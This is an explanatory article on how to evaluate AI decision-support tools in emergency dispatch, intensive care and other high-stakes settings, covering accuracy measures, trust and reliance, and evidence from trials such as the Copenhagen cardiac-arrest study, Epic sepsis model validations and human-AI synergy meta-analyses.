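# How to evaluate AI decision support in high-stakes human-AI teams: accuracy, trust and situated judgement

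## What AI decision support does and what an evaluation can ask

AI decision support is software that gives a person a prediction, an alert or a recommended action and leaves the decision to them. Emergency dispatchers, trauma teams, intensive care staff, pilots and military officers may all use some form of it, often with minutes or seconds to decide. In medicine, the term is old and used loosely. The FDA (2026), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, notes in its guidance on such software that the term has covered computerized reminders and documentation templates as well as help with diagnosis.

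Researchers often call the people and the software together a human-AI team. "Team" here means only that the decision results from their combined work, not that the software is a colleague.

An evaluation of such a system can test whether its output is correct, whether the team decides better with it, whether people follow it when they should, or whether the patient or the crew ends up better off. The answers can differ because the outcome also depends on what happens after the system produces its output.

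### From data to outcome

*Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* (Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that shows the steps. A patient in intensive care is recovering as expected, a week after a diagnosis of septic shock. Software uses the patient's measurements over time to estimate the probability that the patient will need intubation (a breathing tube in the windpipe) within 48 hours. When the estimate passes 50 percent, the care team gets an alert. A clinician goes to the bedside and finds the patient looking well. The unit already takes vital signs every hour, nothing about the patient's condition justifies more breathing support, and further tests would probably not change anyone's mind, so the team carries on as before. Vinnakota and colleagues point out that a near-perfect model would leave the team in the same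 position.

| Step | In the intubation case | What an evaluation can measure there |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs | The patient's measurements over time | Whether the data are complete, and what they leave out |
| Model output | A probability of intubation within 48 hours | Calibration; how well the model separates patients who will need a tube from the rest |
| Threshold | Alert above 50 percent | Sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value |
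| Display | A message to the care team | Whether staff notice it, and how much attention it costs them |
| Interpretation | The clinician examines the patient and judges the risk to be low | Trust; understanding of the output; its fit with the case as the clinician sees it |
| Decision and action | No change in care | Reliance; changed decisions; quality of the team's decisions |
| Outcome | The patient deteriorates or does not | Survival, complications, length of stay |

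Somebody chooses the threshold; it is not a property of the model. At 30 percent, the same software would catch at least as many patients who go on to need a tube, but would interrupt the staff more often. The table has no separate row for two kinds of evaluation. One follows how people and the system work together over many cases, including those where the system errs. The other examines the rules, roles and monitoring under which an institution runs the whole sequence.

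Health informatics calls this sequence the information value chain. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a systematic review, describes the chain for electronic records. A clinician opens the record, finds something, makes a decision, and orders a test or a drug, and the outcome may then change. Each step has its own measures, and success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. None of the studies in the review used a theory of this kind to guide its evaluation, so they had little basis for choosing one outcome measure over another.

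The chain rests on an idea from decision theory. *The medium, the message and the measure*, a review of telehealth, gives the formula:

value of information = expected utility of the new course of action − expected utility of carrying on as before

Expected utility here is the probability of improvement or survival, multiplied by a value that allows for cost, pain and suffering. If the information changes nothing, the difference in expected utility is zero, however accurate the information was. Vinnakota and colleagues give a second example, software that spots a badly placed breathing tube on a routine chest X-ray. Bedside staff already detect this within minutes and with high accuracy, so the software's correct alerts give them something to verify and no clinical gain.

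The late steps matter to patients, but they are slow and expensive to measure. Vinnakota and colleagues observe that few decision support systems have improved patient outcomes in randomized trials. Evaluators therefore look for a step to measure in the middle of the chain. *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* recommends counting changed decisions instead of appropriate decisions, because changes are easier to measure. However, a count of changes alone does not distinguish a corrected mistake from an abandoned good plan.

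### The basic measures

A phone app that warns of rain can illustrate the vocabulary. Suppose it rains on 20 out of 100 days. The app warns on 28 days, and it rains on 16 of those.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 68 of the 80 dry days, or 85 percent. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that in a hospital, higher sensitivity means fewer missed diagnoses, and higher specificity means fewer false positives that could lead to harmful overtreatment.

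Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be real, here 16 of 28, or 57 percent. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends directly on how common the event is. If the app had the same sensitivity and specificity in a desert where rain falls on 20 days in 1,000, it would give 163 warnings over 1,000 days, of which 16 would be right, about one in ten. The same arithmetic applies to alerts for rare emergencies.

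All three figures require a reference answer, which is the outcome or expert verdict the evaluator scores the output against. People often dispute that answer for a medical or tactical decision, whereas nobody disputes it for rain.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If rain falls on about 70 of the 100 days for which a weather app gave a 70 percent chance, the app is well calibrated at that level. An app can be well calibrated without being useful. If it showed the yearly average chance of rain every morning, it would be perfectly calibrated over the year but would not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a given day.

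The remaining terms concern the user. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on trust between people and in machines, defines trust as a person's attitude that another person or a machine will help them reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the umbrella at home because the app shows sun. The two often go together, but an operator may trust an automated system and still not use it, for instance because they have no time to engage it. Lee and See also apply calibration to trust, where it means a match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do.

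Reliance is behaviour, so an evaluator can measure it, for example as the share of final decisions that agree with the model. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* reanalyses an experiment by Lu and Yin in which 466 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Some had help from a model designed to be right half the time, others from one designed to be right 80 percent of the time. Average agreement with the model was 64 percent in the first group and 66 percent in the second. Laypeople predicting dating choices are very different from clinicians in a trauma bay, but the models' accuracy could not have predicted these figures. An evaluator usually wants to know whether reliance is appropriate, meaning that people follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The rate of agreement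 alone doesn't show this.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, where the person follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where the person fails to act because no prompt came. Someone who goes out without an umbrella under a black sky because the weather app shows sun makes an error of commission. It is an error of omission if they never check the sky because their phone sent no alert. Lee and See describe a more serious case, in which the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

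### High-stakes and time-critical settings

In high-stakes settings, mistakes can cause harm that is hard to reverse, and the people deciding have incomplete information and little time to check it. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) helped to found naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in real working conditions. Its opening chapter reviews eight characteristics of such situations, including high stakes, time stress, ill-structured problems, changing conditions, competing goals and decisions shared among several people. Another is that actions feed back into the problem. After a trauma team gives blood, for example, its next decision depends on whether the patient's blood pressure rises. A test that presents one finished case at a time, with no time limit, removes several of these characteristics.

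The FDA's guidance holds that a clinician with a critical, time-sensitive task is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation independently, and that automation bias grows when action is urgent. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, describes software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce medical device requirements on this software. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it stays under the agency's oversight as a device. This legal classification is not a finding about either product's quality, but it treats the time a person has for checking as part of what defines the product.

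### Kinds of decision support

An alert is either on or off, and it interrupts staff when it is on. Evaluators therefore count the real cases it catches, how early it catches them, and how many useless interruptions it causes. In many hospital settings, staff override or ignore 70 to 80 percent of alerts. Researchers cited by Vinnakota and colleagues interpret rates that high as a sign that the alerts give people nothing to act on.

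With a risk score, the user decides how high a risk calls for action. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that estimates the chance of death within 90 days and within a year of a lung transplant. Calibration matters most for a tool like this, because a surgeon and a patient weighing 10 percent against 30 percent need those figures to match how often such patients actually die.

Some systems offer ranked options, such as a prioritized list of treatments for an irregular heart rhythm. An evaluation can check whether an acceptable option appears near the top, whether anything important is missing, and whether people read past the first option.

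A recommended action is harder to assess, because the record shows what happened after the action taken but not what would have happened after the alternative. Vinnakota and colleagues imagine software that recommends changes to a ventilator after heart surgery to reduce deaths within 90 days. Survival at 90 days is weak evidence of whether one particular adjustment was good. The evaluator needs a comparison group, a panel of experts, or a narrower question that can be answered sooner.

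Conversational assistants, built on large language models, take questions in ordinary language. Their output changes with the wording of the question, so there is no fixed set of outputs to score, and their fluent answers affect readers in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 recent works on people and AI in decision support. In one, on loan decisions, conversational explanations raised users' confidence and trust but also increased over-reliance and lowered their measured understanding of the model. Evaluators relying on a satisfaction survey would have judged those explanations a success. Many of the studies in the review lasted a single session, so they can't show whether the effect wears off with experience.

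### Two views of what makes advice good

One view holds that when an AI system is more accurate than the people it advises, they should mostly follow its advice, and that their departures from it are mostly errors. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* makes this case for general readers. It cites a study of lung cancer diagnosis in which experienced radiologists were about 60 percent accurate and an AI system was 80 percent accurate. It also reports that people helped by such systems in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching often do worse than the system would have done alone. It suggests that this happens because people who are responsible for a decision want to contribute something, underestimate how good the system is, and trust human judgement more.

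Simple arithmetic supports this view. Suppose yes-or-no advice is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a clinician overrides it in 20. If 8 of the overrides correct a mistake and 12 replace good advice with a wrong answer, the team is right in 76 cases. Overriding improves accuracy only when the software is wrong in more than half of the cases people override, so they must be good at recognising its mistakes. In-Mind argues against removing people from the decision, since that would give up any chance of synergy, where the team does better than either the people or the AI alone. It calls for systems that indicate when they are likely to be wrong.

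The other view is that the score leaves out things that matter. Coiera (2019), in *The Last Mile*, discusses software that detects thyroid cancer on scans at least as well as human readers do. He argues that doctors already diagnose and treat thyroid cancer too often, so patients need less aggressive management, which better detection does not provide. Vinnakota and colleagues make a related point about the ventilator. The right setting depends on competing priorities, the patient's other illnesses and how much risk the treating team will accept, and training data may not contain these. A practitioner who weighs them is using situated judgement, which is judgement about what to do in this case, with these people, now. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that evaluators should assess before deployment how well people and AI work together, as well as holding the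 AI to a performance standard.

Suppose a dispatcher ignores the recommended ambulance and sends a different one because she knows that a bridge is closed. If the reference answer is the unit that the protocol prescribes, her choice is logged as an error, and defenders of situated judgement will say that the log is wrong. Defenders of the accurate system will reply that every override seems justified to the person making it, and that many turn out to be hunches. An evaluator can try to find out how many of a service's overrides rest on knowledge like hers and how many on hunches, provided that someone recorded the dispatchers' reasons.

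## Technical accuracy and what it leaves out

An accuracy figure is the share of test cases in which the system's output, at a chosen threshold, matches the reference answer. A hospital or dispatch centre can rely on this figure only if the reference answers are valid, the test cases resemble those its own staff handle, and the threshold suits the consequences of each kind of error there.

### The conditions behind an accuracy figure

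Some emergencies have a reference answer that hardly anyone would dispute, such as a registry record confirming that a patient's heart had stopped. Deterioration on a hospital ward is vaguer. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 systems that hospitals use to predict deterioration and found that, between them, they defined it by ten different outcomes. Eleven systems counted death in hospital, nine an unplanned move to intensive care, and four cardiac arrest. Two systems that report the same sensitivity may therefore be good at predicting different things. A move to intensive care also depends on what staff decide, and prompt treatment can prevent the event that the software predicted.

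Comparisons between AI and people need the same care, because the result can depend on how the people's performance is measured. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that emergency call staff's sensitivity for stroke was 63.4 percent when researchers counted only the codes the staff had entered, and 76.8 percent under a revised method that looked beyond the codes. A model with a sensitivity of 70 percent would outperform the staff under the first method but not the second.

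The same study shows how much results depend on the choice of test cases. Iversen and colleagues built a model that combines the words of an emergency call with the patient's medical history, and tested it on 2,980 calls to the centre in Bergen, Norway, 23 percent of which concerned strokes. The model had a sensitivity of 80.6 percent, a specificity of 79.6 percent and a positive predictive value of 54.1 percent. The researchers caution that the high share of strokes may inflate the positive predictive value. The centre handles about 56,000 calls a year, and Bergen had about 650 stroke patients a year, so perhaps one call in 86 concerns a stroke. At that rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of roughly 4 percent.

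The right threshold depends on costs. Let p be the probability that an emergency is real, B the benefit of responding to a real one, and C the cost of responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which gives

threshold = C ÷ (B + C)

If catching one cardiac arrest is worth 50 needless responses, the system should alert at any probability above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. This threshold works only if the system's probabilities are well calibrated.

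A single figure for overall accuracy treats overrating and underrating a case's urgency as equally bad. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) describes a triage model that was right in 60.8 percent of cases, against 47.6 percent for call-centre specialists. The model overrated fewer cases (31.1 percent against 45.7) but underrated more (8.1 percent against 6.7). On these numbers, the model is better only if underrating a case is less than about ten times as bad as overrating one.

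### The Copenhagen emergency-call trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that analysed live emergency calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions before the ambulance arrives, so a patient whose arrest is missed loses minutes of treatment. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of additional training. Every second, the model estimated the probability of cardiac arrest from the conversation so far. Once the estimate passed a preset threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they followed it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

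The model processed 169,049 calls. The Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry, used as the reference standard, confirmed 1,110 cardiac arrests among them, excluding those witnessed by an ambulance crew.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

A specificity of 97.4 percent sounds excellent, and yet fewer than one alert in five was right. As with the rain warnings in the desert, the reason is a low base rate. Only 0.7 percent of the calls concerned a cardiac arrest, and the positive predictive value follows in three steps:

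1. Of the 1,110 arrests, the model flagged 85.0 percent, which is about 944 correct alerts.
2. Of the other 167,939 calls, it wrongly flagged 2.6 percent, which is about 4,366 false alerts.
3. The share of correct alerts is 944 ÷ (944 + 4,366), or 17.8 percent.

By the same arithmetic, the dispatchers correctly identified about 860 arrests and raised about 670 false alarms. The model caught about 83 more arrests and raised about 3,700 more false alarms, or about 44 for each additional arrest. Overall accuracy would be a useless measure here, because software that never raised an alert would score 99.3 percent, higher than the Copenhagen model's 97.3 percent or so.

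The randomised part of the trial tested whether the alerts helped. Whenever the model flagged a call, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher the alert or hid it. The investigators excluded false alerts and some other calls, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation, which left 654 confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1 percent) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, and dispatchers gave instructions for chest compressions in 64.8 percent of calls with the alert and 61.9 percent without it.

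### Whether the dispatchers ignored a better machine

The usual reading is that the model was better than the dispatchers at recognising cardiac arrests, and that they were wrong to ignore it. Blomberg and colleagues lean towards this reading, writing that dispatchers appeared not to comply with the alerts and that more training might have helped. Some evidence supports it. On average, dispatchers who were shown the alert recognised an arrest 20 seconds after it appeared. The control group took 22 seconds from when the hidden alert would have appeared, so seeing the alert made little difference to the average time. Dispatchers also missed 22 arrests that the model had flagged on their screens.

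However, the trial's design makes the model look better than it is. The trial randomised only calls that the model had flagged, then kept only those that the registry confirmed as arrests. The model was therefore right on all 654 calls in the comparison, which excluded the roughly 166 arrests it missed over the whole period.

The control group recognized 90.5 percent, which also left little room for improvement. Even dispatchers who obeyed every alert could have gained only 9.5 points. The investigators had planned for a 10-point difference, based on the gap between model and dispatchers in an earlier study. A trial of this size could detect the effect of near-total obedience but would probably miss a modest benefit. By the usual approximation, the counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. Blomberg and colleagues add that dispatchers may have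 learned from earlier alerts and then done better on control calls, which would shrink the difference further.

In the group that saw alerts, 2,122 of the 2,581 flagged calls (82 percent) were not confirmed arrests. These false alerts are the dispatchers' best excuse, because anyone who had worked with the system for a few months had reason to trust what they heard on a call over the alert.

This excuse has limits, though. When the system issued an alert, the chance that the call concerned a cardiac arrest rose from under 1 percent to about 18 percent, which may be enough to act on when a missed arrest can be fatal. Nearly two-thirds of the false alerts also concerned calls that received the full cardiac arrest response anyway. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that obeying every alert would have meant 1,519 additional full responses, raising the number of ambulances sent with lights and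 sirens by 2.7 percent. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests across the two groups, or one for about every 28 additional responses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances the city can spare and how many of those 54 patients would have survived, which the trial did not test. The trial is good evidence that this alert changed little, but only weak evidence that the dispatchers were wrong to discount it.

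### Emergency dispatch since Copenhagen

The null result was not typical of medical AI even then. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 39 randomised trials up to July 2021, and AI-assisted care did better than usual care in 30 of them. But many of the trials were small, 15 concerned endoscopy, and only the Copenhagen trial came from emergency medicine.

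A later audit, *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), examined the calls that the Copenhagen model got wrong. It found that in 31 percent of the arrests the model missed, the caller described a completely different condition. In 28 percent the patient was reportedly breathing normally, and in 23 percent there was a language barrier. Among the false alerts, 28 percent concerned patients whom callers described as unconscious, and 13 percent concerned people already beyond resuscitation. Better speech recognition might help with the language barriers, but it would help less when a caller wrongly reports that the patient is breathing.

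Speech and language software has improved a lot since 2019, but the evidence on dispatch has not kept up. Lee and colleagues searched for studies from January 2021 to August 2026 and found 18, including two randomised trials, one of them the Copenhagen trial. Eleven studies developed a model from past records, but none of those eleven tested the model on independent data from elsewhere or checked its calibration. The two studies of large language models used simulated calls or scenarios. News coverage can make such work sound more advanced than it is. The study behind UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* was a proof of concept that compared AI-generated instructions with dispatchers' instructions on 12 real calls.

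Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, ran the other randomised trial, in two Swedish regions between 2021 and 2024. The trial covered situations where at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance came free. In a random half of these situations, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient whom the model rated at highest risk. A decision counted as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose first measured vital signs gave the worst score on a standard early warning scale. The researchers chose this measure partly because they had not trained the model on it, so the model had no built-in advantage over the dispatchers.

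Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3 percent of situations when the model's choice of patient was marked and in 62.5 percent when it was not (P = .047). Random choice would have scored 55.7 percent, partly because ties counted as correct. Dispatchers picked the model's patient 80.9 percent of the time with the marking and 54.0 percent without it. If they had always followed the model, they would have been right in 72.2 percent of situations.

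This result is fragile. The investigators stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500. They also estimated some missing vital signs, and they acknowledge that changing the random seed used for this can make a significant result non-significant. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias. Still, the Swedish tool clearly changed what people did, even with advice that was far from perfect. The task may explain this. A Swedish dispatcher had to choose between patients anyway, and the marking bore directly on that choice, whereas the Copenhagen alert arrived in the middle of a conversation and was usually false.

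### Sepsis and deterioration alerts

Hospitals have more experience with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. Many American hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies their electronic health records. Because the model is proprietary, outsiders depend on external validation, which means testing it on patients other than those its developers used.

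The first version of the Epic sepsis model did badly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients that found a sensitivity of 33 percent and a positive predictive value of 12 percent. In the paper's own study, in two county emergency departments in Houston, sensitivity was 14.7 percent and positive predictive value was 7.6 percent. The model missed about six out of seven patients with sepsis there, and about 12 out of 13 alerts were false.

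The median lead time in Houston was zero minutes, so at least half of the alerts gave staff no head start. Sensitivity doesn't account for timing. Suppose that 100 patients have sepsis and a model flags 60 of them, but 40 of the flags appear after a doctor has already ordered antibiotics. The sensitivity is 60 percent, yet only 20 patients could have received treatment sooner because of the alert. The inputs to Epic's first version included medication data, and a new prescription often means that a clinician already suspects something. A model with such inputs may score well partly by detecting what staff have already noticed. An evaluator can check for this by counting only the alerts that come before the first antibiotic or blood culture.

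Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hospital trains it on its own patients, using an international consensus definition of sepsis. Evaluations of this version often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would achieve 0.5. The 2026 study *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, apparently a clear improvement. It also found a low positive predictive value, a heavy alert burden, and large differences between institutions. It advises hospitals to validate the model locally and find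 ways to silence alerts.

An AUC covers all possible thresholds at once, so it doesn't show how many false alerts a hospital should expect at the threshold it has chosen. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, therefore calls for sensitivity and positive predictive value at thresholds that clinicians would use. Even these measures depend on what the evaluator counts as one case. The software updates a patient's score repeatedly during a hospital stay, so an evaluation can count each stay once, typically by asking whether the score ever passed the threshold, or it can judge every prediction separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, from 2026, did both for the second version of Epic's model. Counted by stay, the AUC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5 percent. Counted by prediction, the AUC fell to 0.62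 and the positive predictive value to about 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The second count is closer to what a nurse experiences when responding to each alert as it comes.

There is less evidence on systems that predict deterioration in general. Van der Vegt and colleagues cite a review of 14 such systems in hospital use. Twelve were supported by analyses of past data, but only one had a published accuracy figure from after it went live. Only one study compared its system with another that hospitals were using, so a hospital choosing between these products has almost no direct comparisons to consult.

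### Accuracy as a necessary condition

Accuracy is still worth testing because advice can improve a decision only when people would have been wrong on their own and the advice gives them something right to act on. If a system never does this, no training programme or screen design can produce a benefit. At best, staff can ignore it and lose only time. In the Houston emergency departments, even a team that acted on every alert within seconds would have had no help from the model with 85 out of 100 septic patients.

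Alerts are often useful even though most of them are wrong. Smoke alarms, for example, go off for burnt toast far more often than for house fires, but they are worth keeping because they are much more likely to sound when there is a fire than when there isn't, and checking the kitchen takes a few seconds. Being more likely to sound during a fire is a kind of accuracy, and without it people would learn nothing from the alarm. This reasoning applies only to alerts that prompt a check. When software recommends a treatment and is wrong most of the time, staff must work out the right treatment themselves in nearly every case, as they would have done without it.

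Defenders of situated judgement can reply that the reference answer may itself be wrong, as with the dispatcher who knew about the closed bridge. If the right answer can be known, evaluators should correct the reference and score the system again. The objection is more serious when experts do not agree on an answer.

Accuracy can also be tested before staff start using a system, with no risk to patients. The Copenhagen system calculated alerts for the control group without showing them to the dispatchers. A hospital can do the same with a sepsis model for a few months, counting how many alerts there would have been, how many were right, and how many came before the first antibiotic. If hardly any were both right and early, the hospital can drop the model before staff have to work with it.

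## Whether people and AI together decide better

A hospital that has run a sepsis model silently for a few months knows how often the software is right. It does not yet know how often its staff will be right once they see the alerts. To find out, an evaluator needs three scores on comparable cases: people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. Two quantities follow from them:

augmentation = team's score − people's score alone

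synergy = team's score − the higher of the two scores alone

Augmentation is positive when people decide more accurately with the AI than without it. Where law or professional rules require a person to decide, an institution can't use the AI alone, so augmentation is the more practical measure. Synergy is still worth calculating there, because a negative value shows how much less accurate the team is than the person or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate.

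### A hundred cases

Suppose a clinician and an AI system answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient needs surgery. The clinician is right in 80 cases and the AI in 85. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a case that misleads one is no more likely than any other to mislead the other. The cases then divide like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
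| Clinician right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Clinician wrong | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be wrong only in the 3 cases that both get wrong, and would score 97. The augmentation would be 17 points and the synergy 12.

The clinician and the AI disagree in 29 cases, and the team's score depends on how the clinician settles them. The team scores 85 if the clinician always sides with the AI and 80 if the clinician never does. Settling them by coin toss gives 82.5 on average, which counts as augmentation even though it involves no judgement. To achieve synergy, the clinician must choose correctly in at least 18 of the 29 cases.

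Real teams fall short of 97, partly because errors are rarely independent. A blurred scan or a misleading history makes a case hard for both the clinician and the AI. If the clinician also fails in 12 of the 15 cases that the AI gets wrong, the team can get at most 88 right. Clinicians also have to judge when the AI is right, using the details of the case, their own confidence, and any confidence figure on the screen. Their own confidence misleads them when they are wrong without suspecting it. Advice can also change the opinion it was supposed to complement. A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may never form the correct view in the 12 cases that would have raised the team's score from the AI's 85 to 97.

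An institution could avoid the last two problems by collecting both opinions separately and combining them with a formula. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) note in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that synergy is well documented for such statistical combinations. However, the formula then makes the decision, so this is no longer decision support. A team is much less certain to gain when a person reads the output and decides.

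### What 106 experiments found

The largest body of evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. This selection rule makes it possible to calculate synergy but excludes tasks that people and AI can do only together.

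The meta-analysis reports results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. This allows experiments with different scoring systems to be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all tasks | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
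| Synergy, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy where people are better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI is better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people, but the team did worse than the better of the two alone. About 85 percent of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. Most decisions in dispatch, triage and aviation resemble these tasks. In creation tasks, participants produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The apparent gain in creation tasks is based on 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

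Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. In classifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent and the team 90 percent. If errors were independent, a team that always chose the right answer when either the person or the AI had it would have scored about 88 percent on the reviews and 95 percent on the birds, so the bird team came much closer to its maximum.

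Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test this, and there may be a simpler explanation. In more than 95 percent of the systems, people made the final decision, so they could always fall back on their own opinion when in doubt. If the person is better than the AI, that opinion already matches the baseline for synergy, and taking advice only when it is right raises the team above it. If the AI is better, the team falls below the baseline each time the person sticks with a worse opinion.

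Showing the AI's confidence and explaining its output are two popular remedies, but neither made a significant difference on average. A third option is to divide the work in advance, so that the AI handles only the parts it does better than people. Only three of the experiments tried this. They found a small gain, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, which includes zero.

These results support In-Mind's argument that people often do worse with an AI than the AI would do alone. They are weaker evidence about any particular system, because results varied across experiments far more than chance would explain. Many experiments used crowdworkers or students, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks researchers study may not resemble how people use AI at work. The literature search ended in June 2023, so most of the evidence predates the wide use of language models.

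### Whether the experiments gave people a chance to learn

Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same 74 studies and argue that most of them put the human participants at a disadvantage. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants never found out whether their answers were right. Without that information, they could not learn when to trust the AI. Only ten studies included conditions with feedback.

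Average synergy was slightly positive with feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly negative without it (−0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its output. In those cases, synergy was clearly negative without feedback (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11) and positive with it (0.30), though the positive estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). A plausible reading is that an explanation makes an AI more convincing whether or not it is right, and that people need to see outcomes before they can tell good explanations from bad ones.

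None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding the factors from the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the effects kept the same direction. They also looked at three studies with data on each successive case, in which participants learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

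Feedback is harder to arrange in an emergency service than in a laboratory. Berger and colleagues point out that feedback must be accurate and prompt to be useful, but a dispatcher may never learn what was wrong with the patient. Even if she does, the patient's outcome also depends on the ambulance crew and the hospital. A service that wants its staff to learn when to trust the software would have to send them patient outcomes, and an evaluation could test whether this helps.

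### Trials of language models

Trials with clinicians have since tested language models, with mixed results. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex diagnostic cases. All could use their usual resources, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, and the interval for the adjusted difference ran from −4 to 8 points. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first diagnosis, but the trial did not test these explanations.

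*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a more encouraging trial of treatment decisions, in which 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about five cases, again with or without GPT-4. The questions had no single right answer, so experts developed the scoring scheme through a Delphi process, revising their judgements over several rounds. Physicians with the model scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. They also took about 119 seconds longer per case, which matters little when planning treatment in a clinic but would be a serious problem for a patient who is bleeding heavily.

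One trial did find synergy. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, randomised 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Students with the model listed the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for those without it, and they also did better than the model alone. They took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for students without the model. The result depends heavily on the choice of cases. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 percent of the students with the model were right and none of those without it were.

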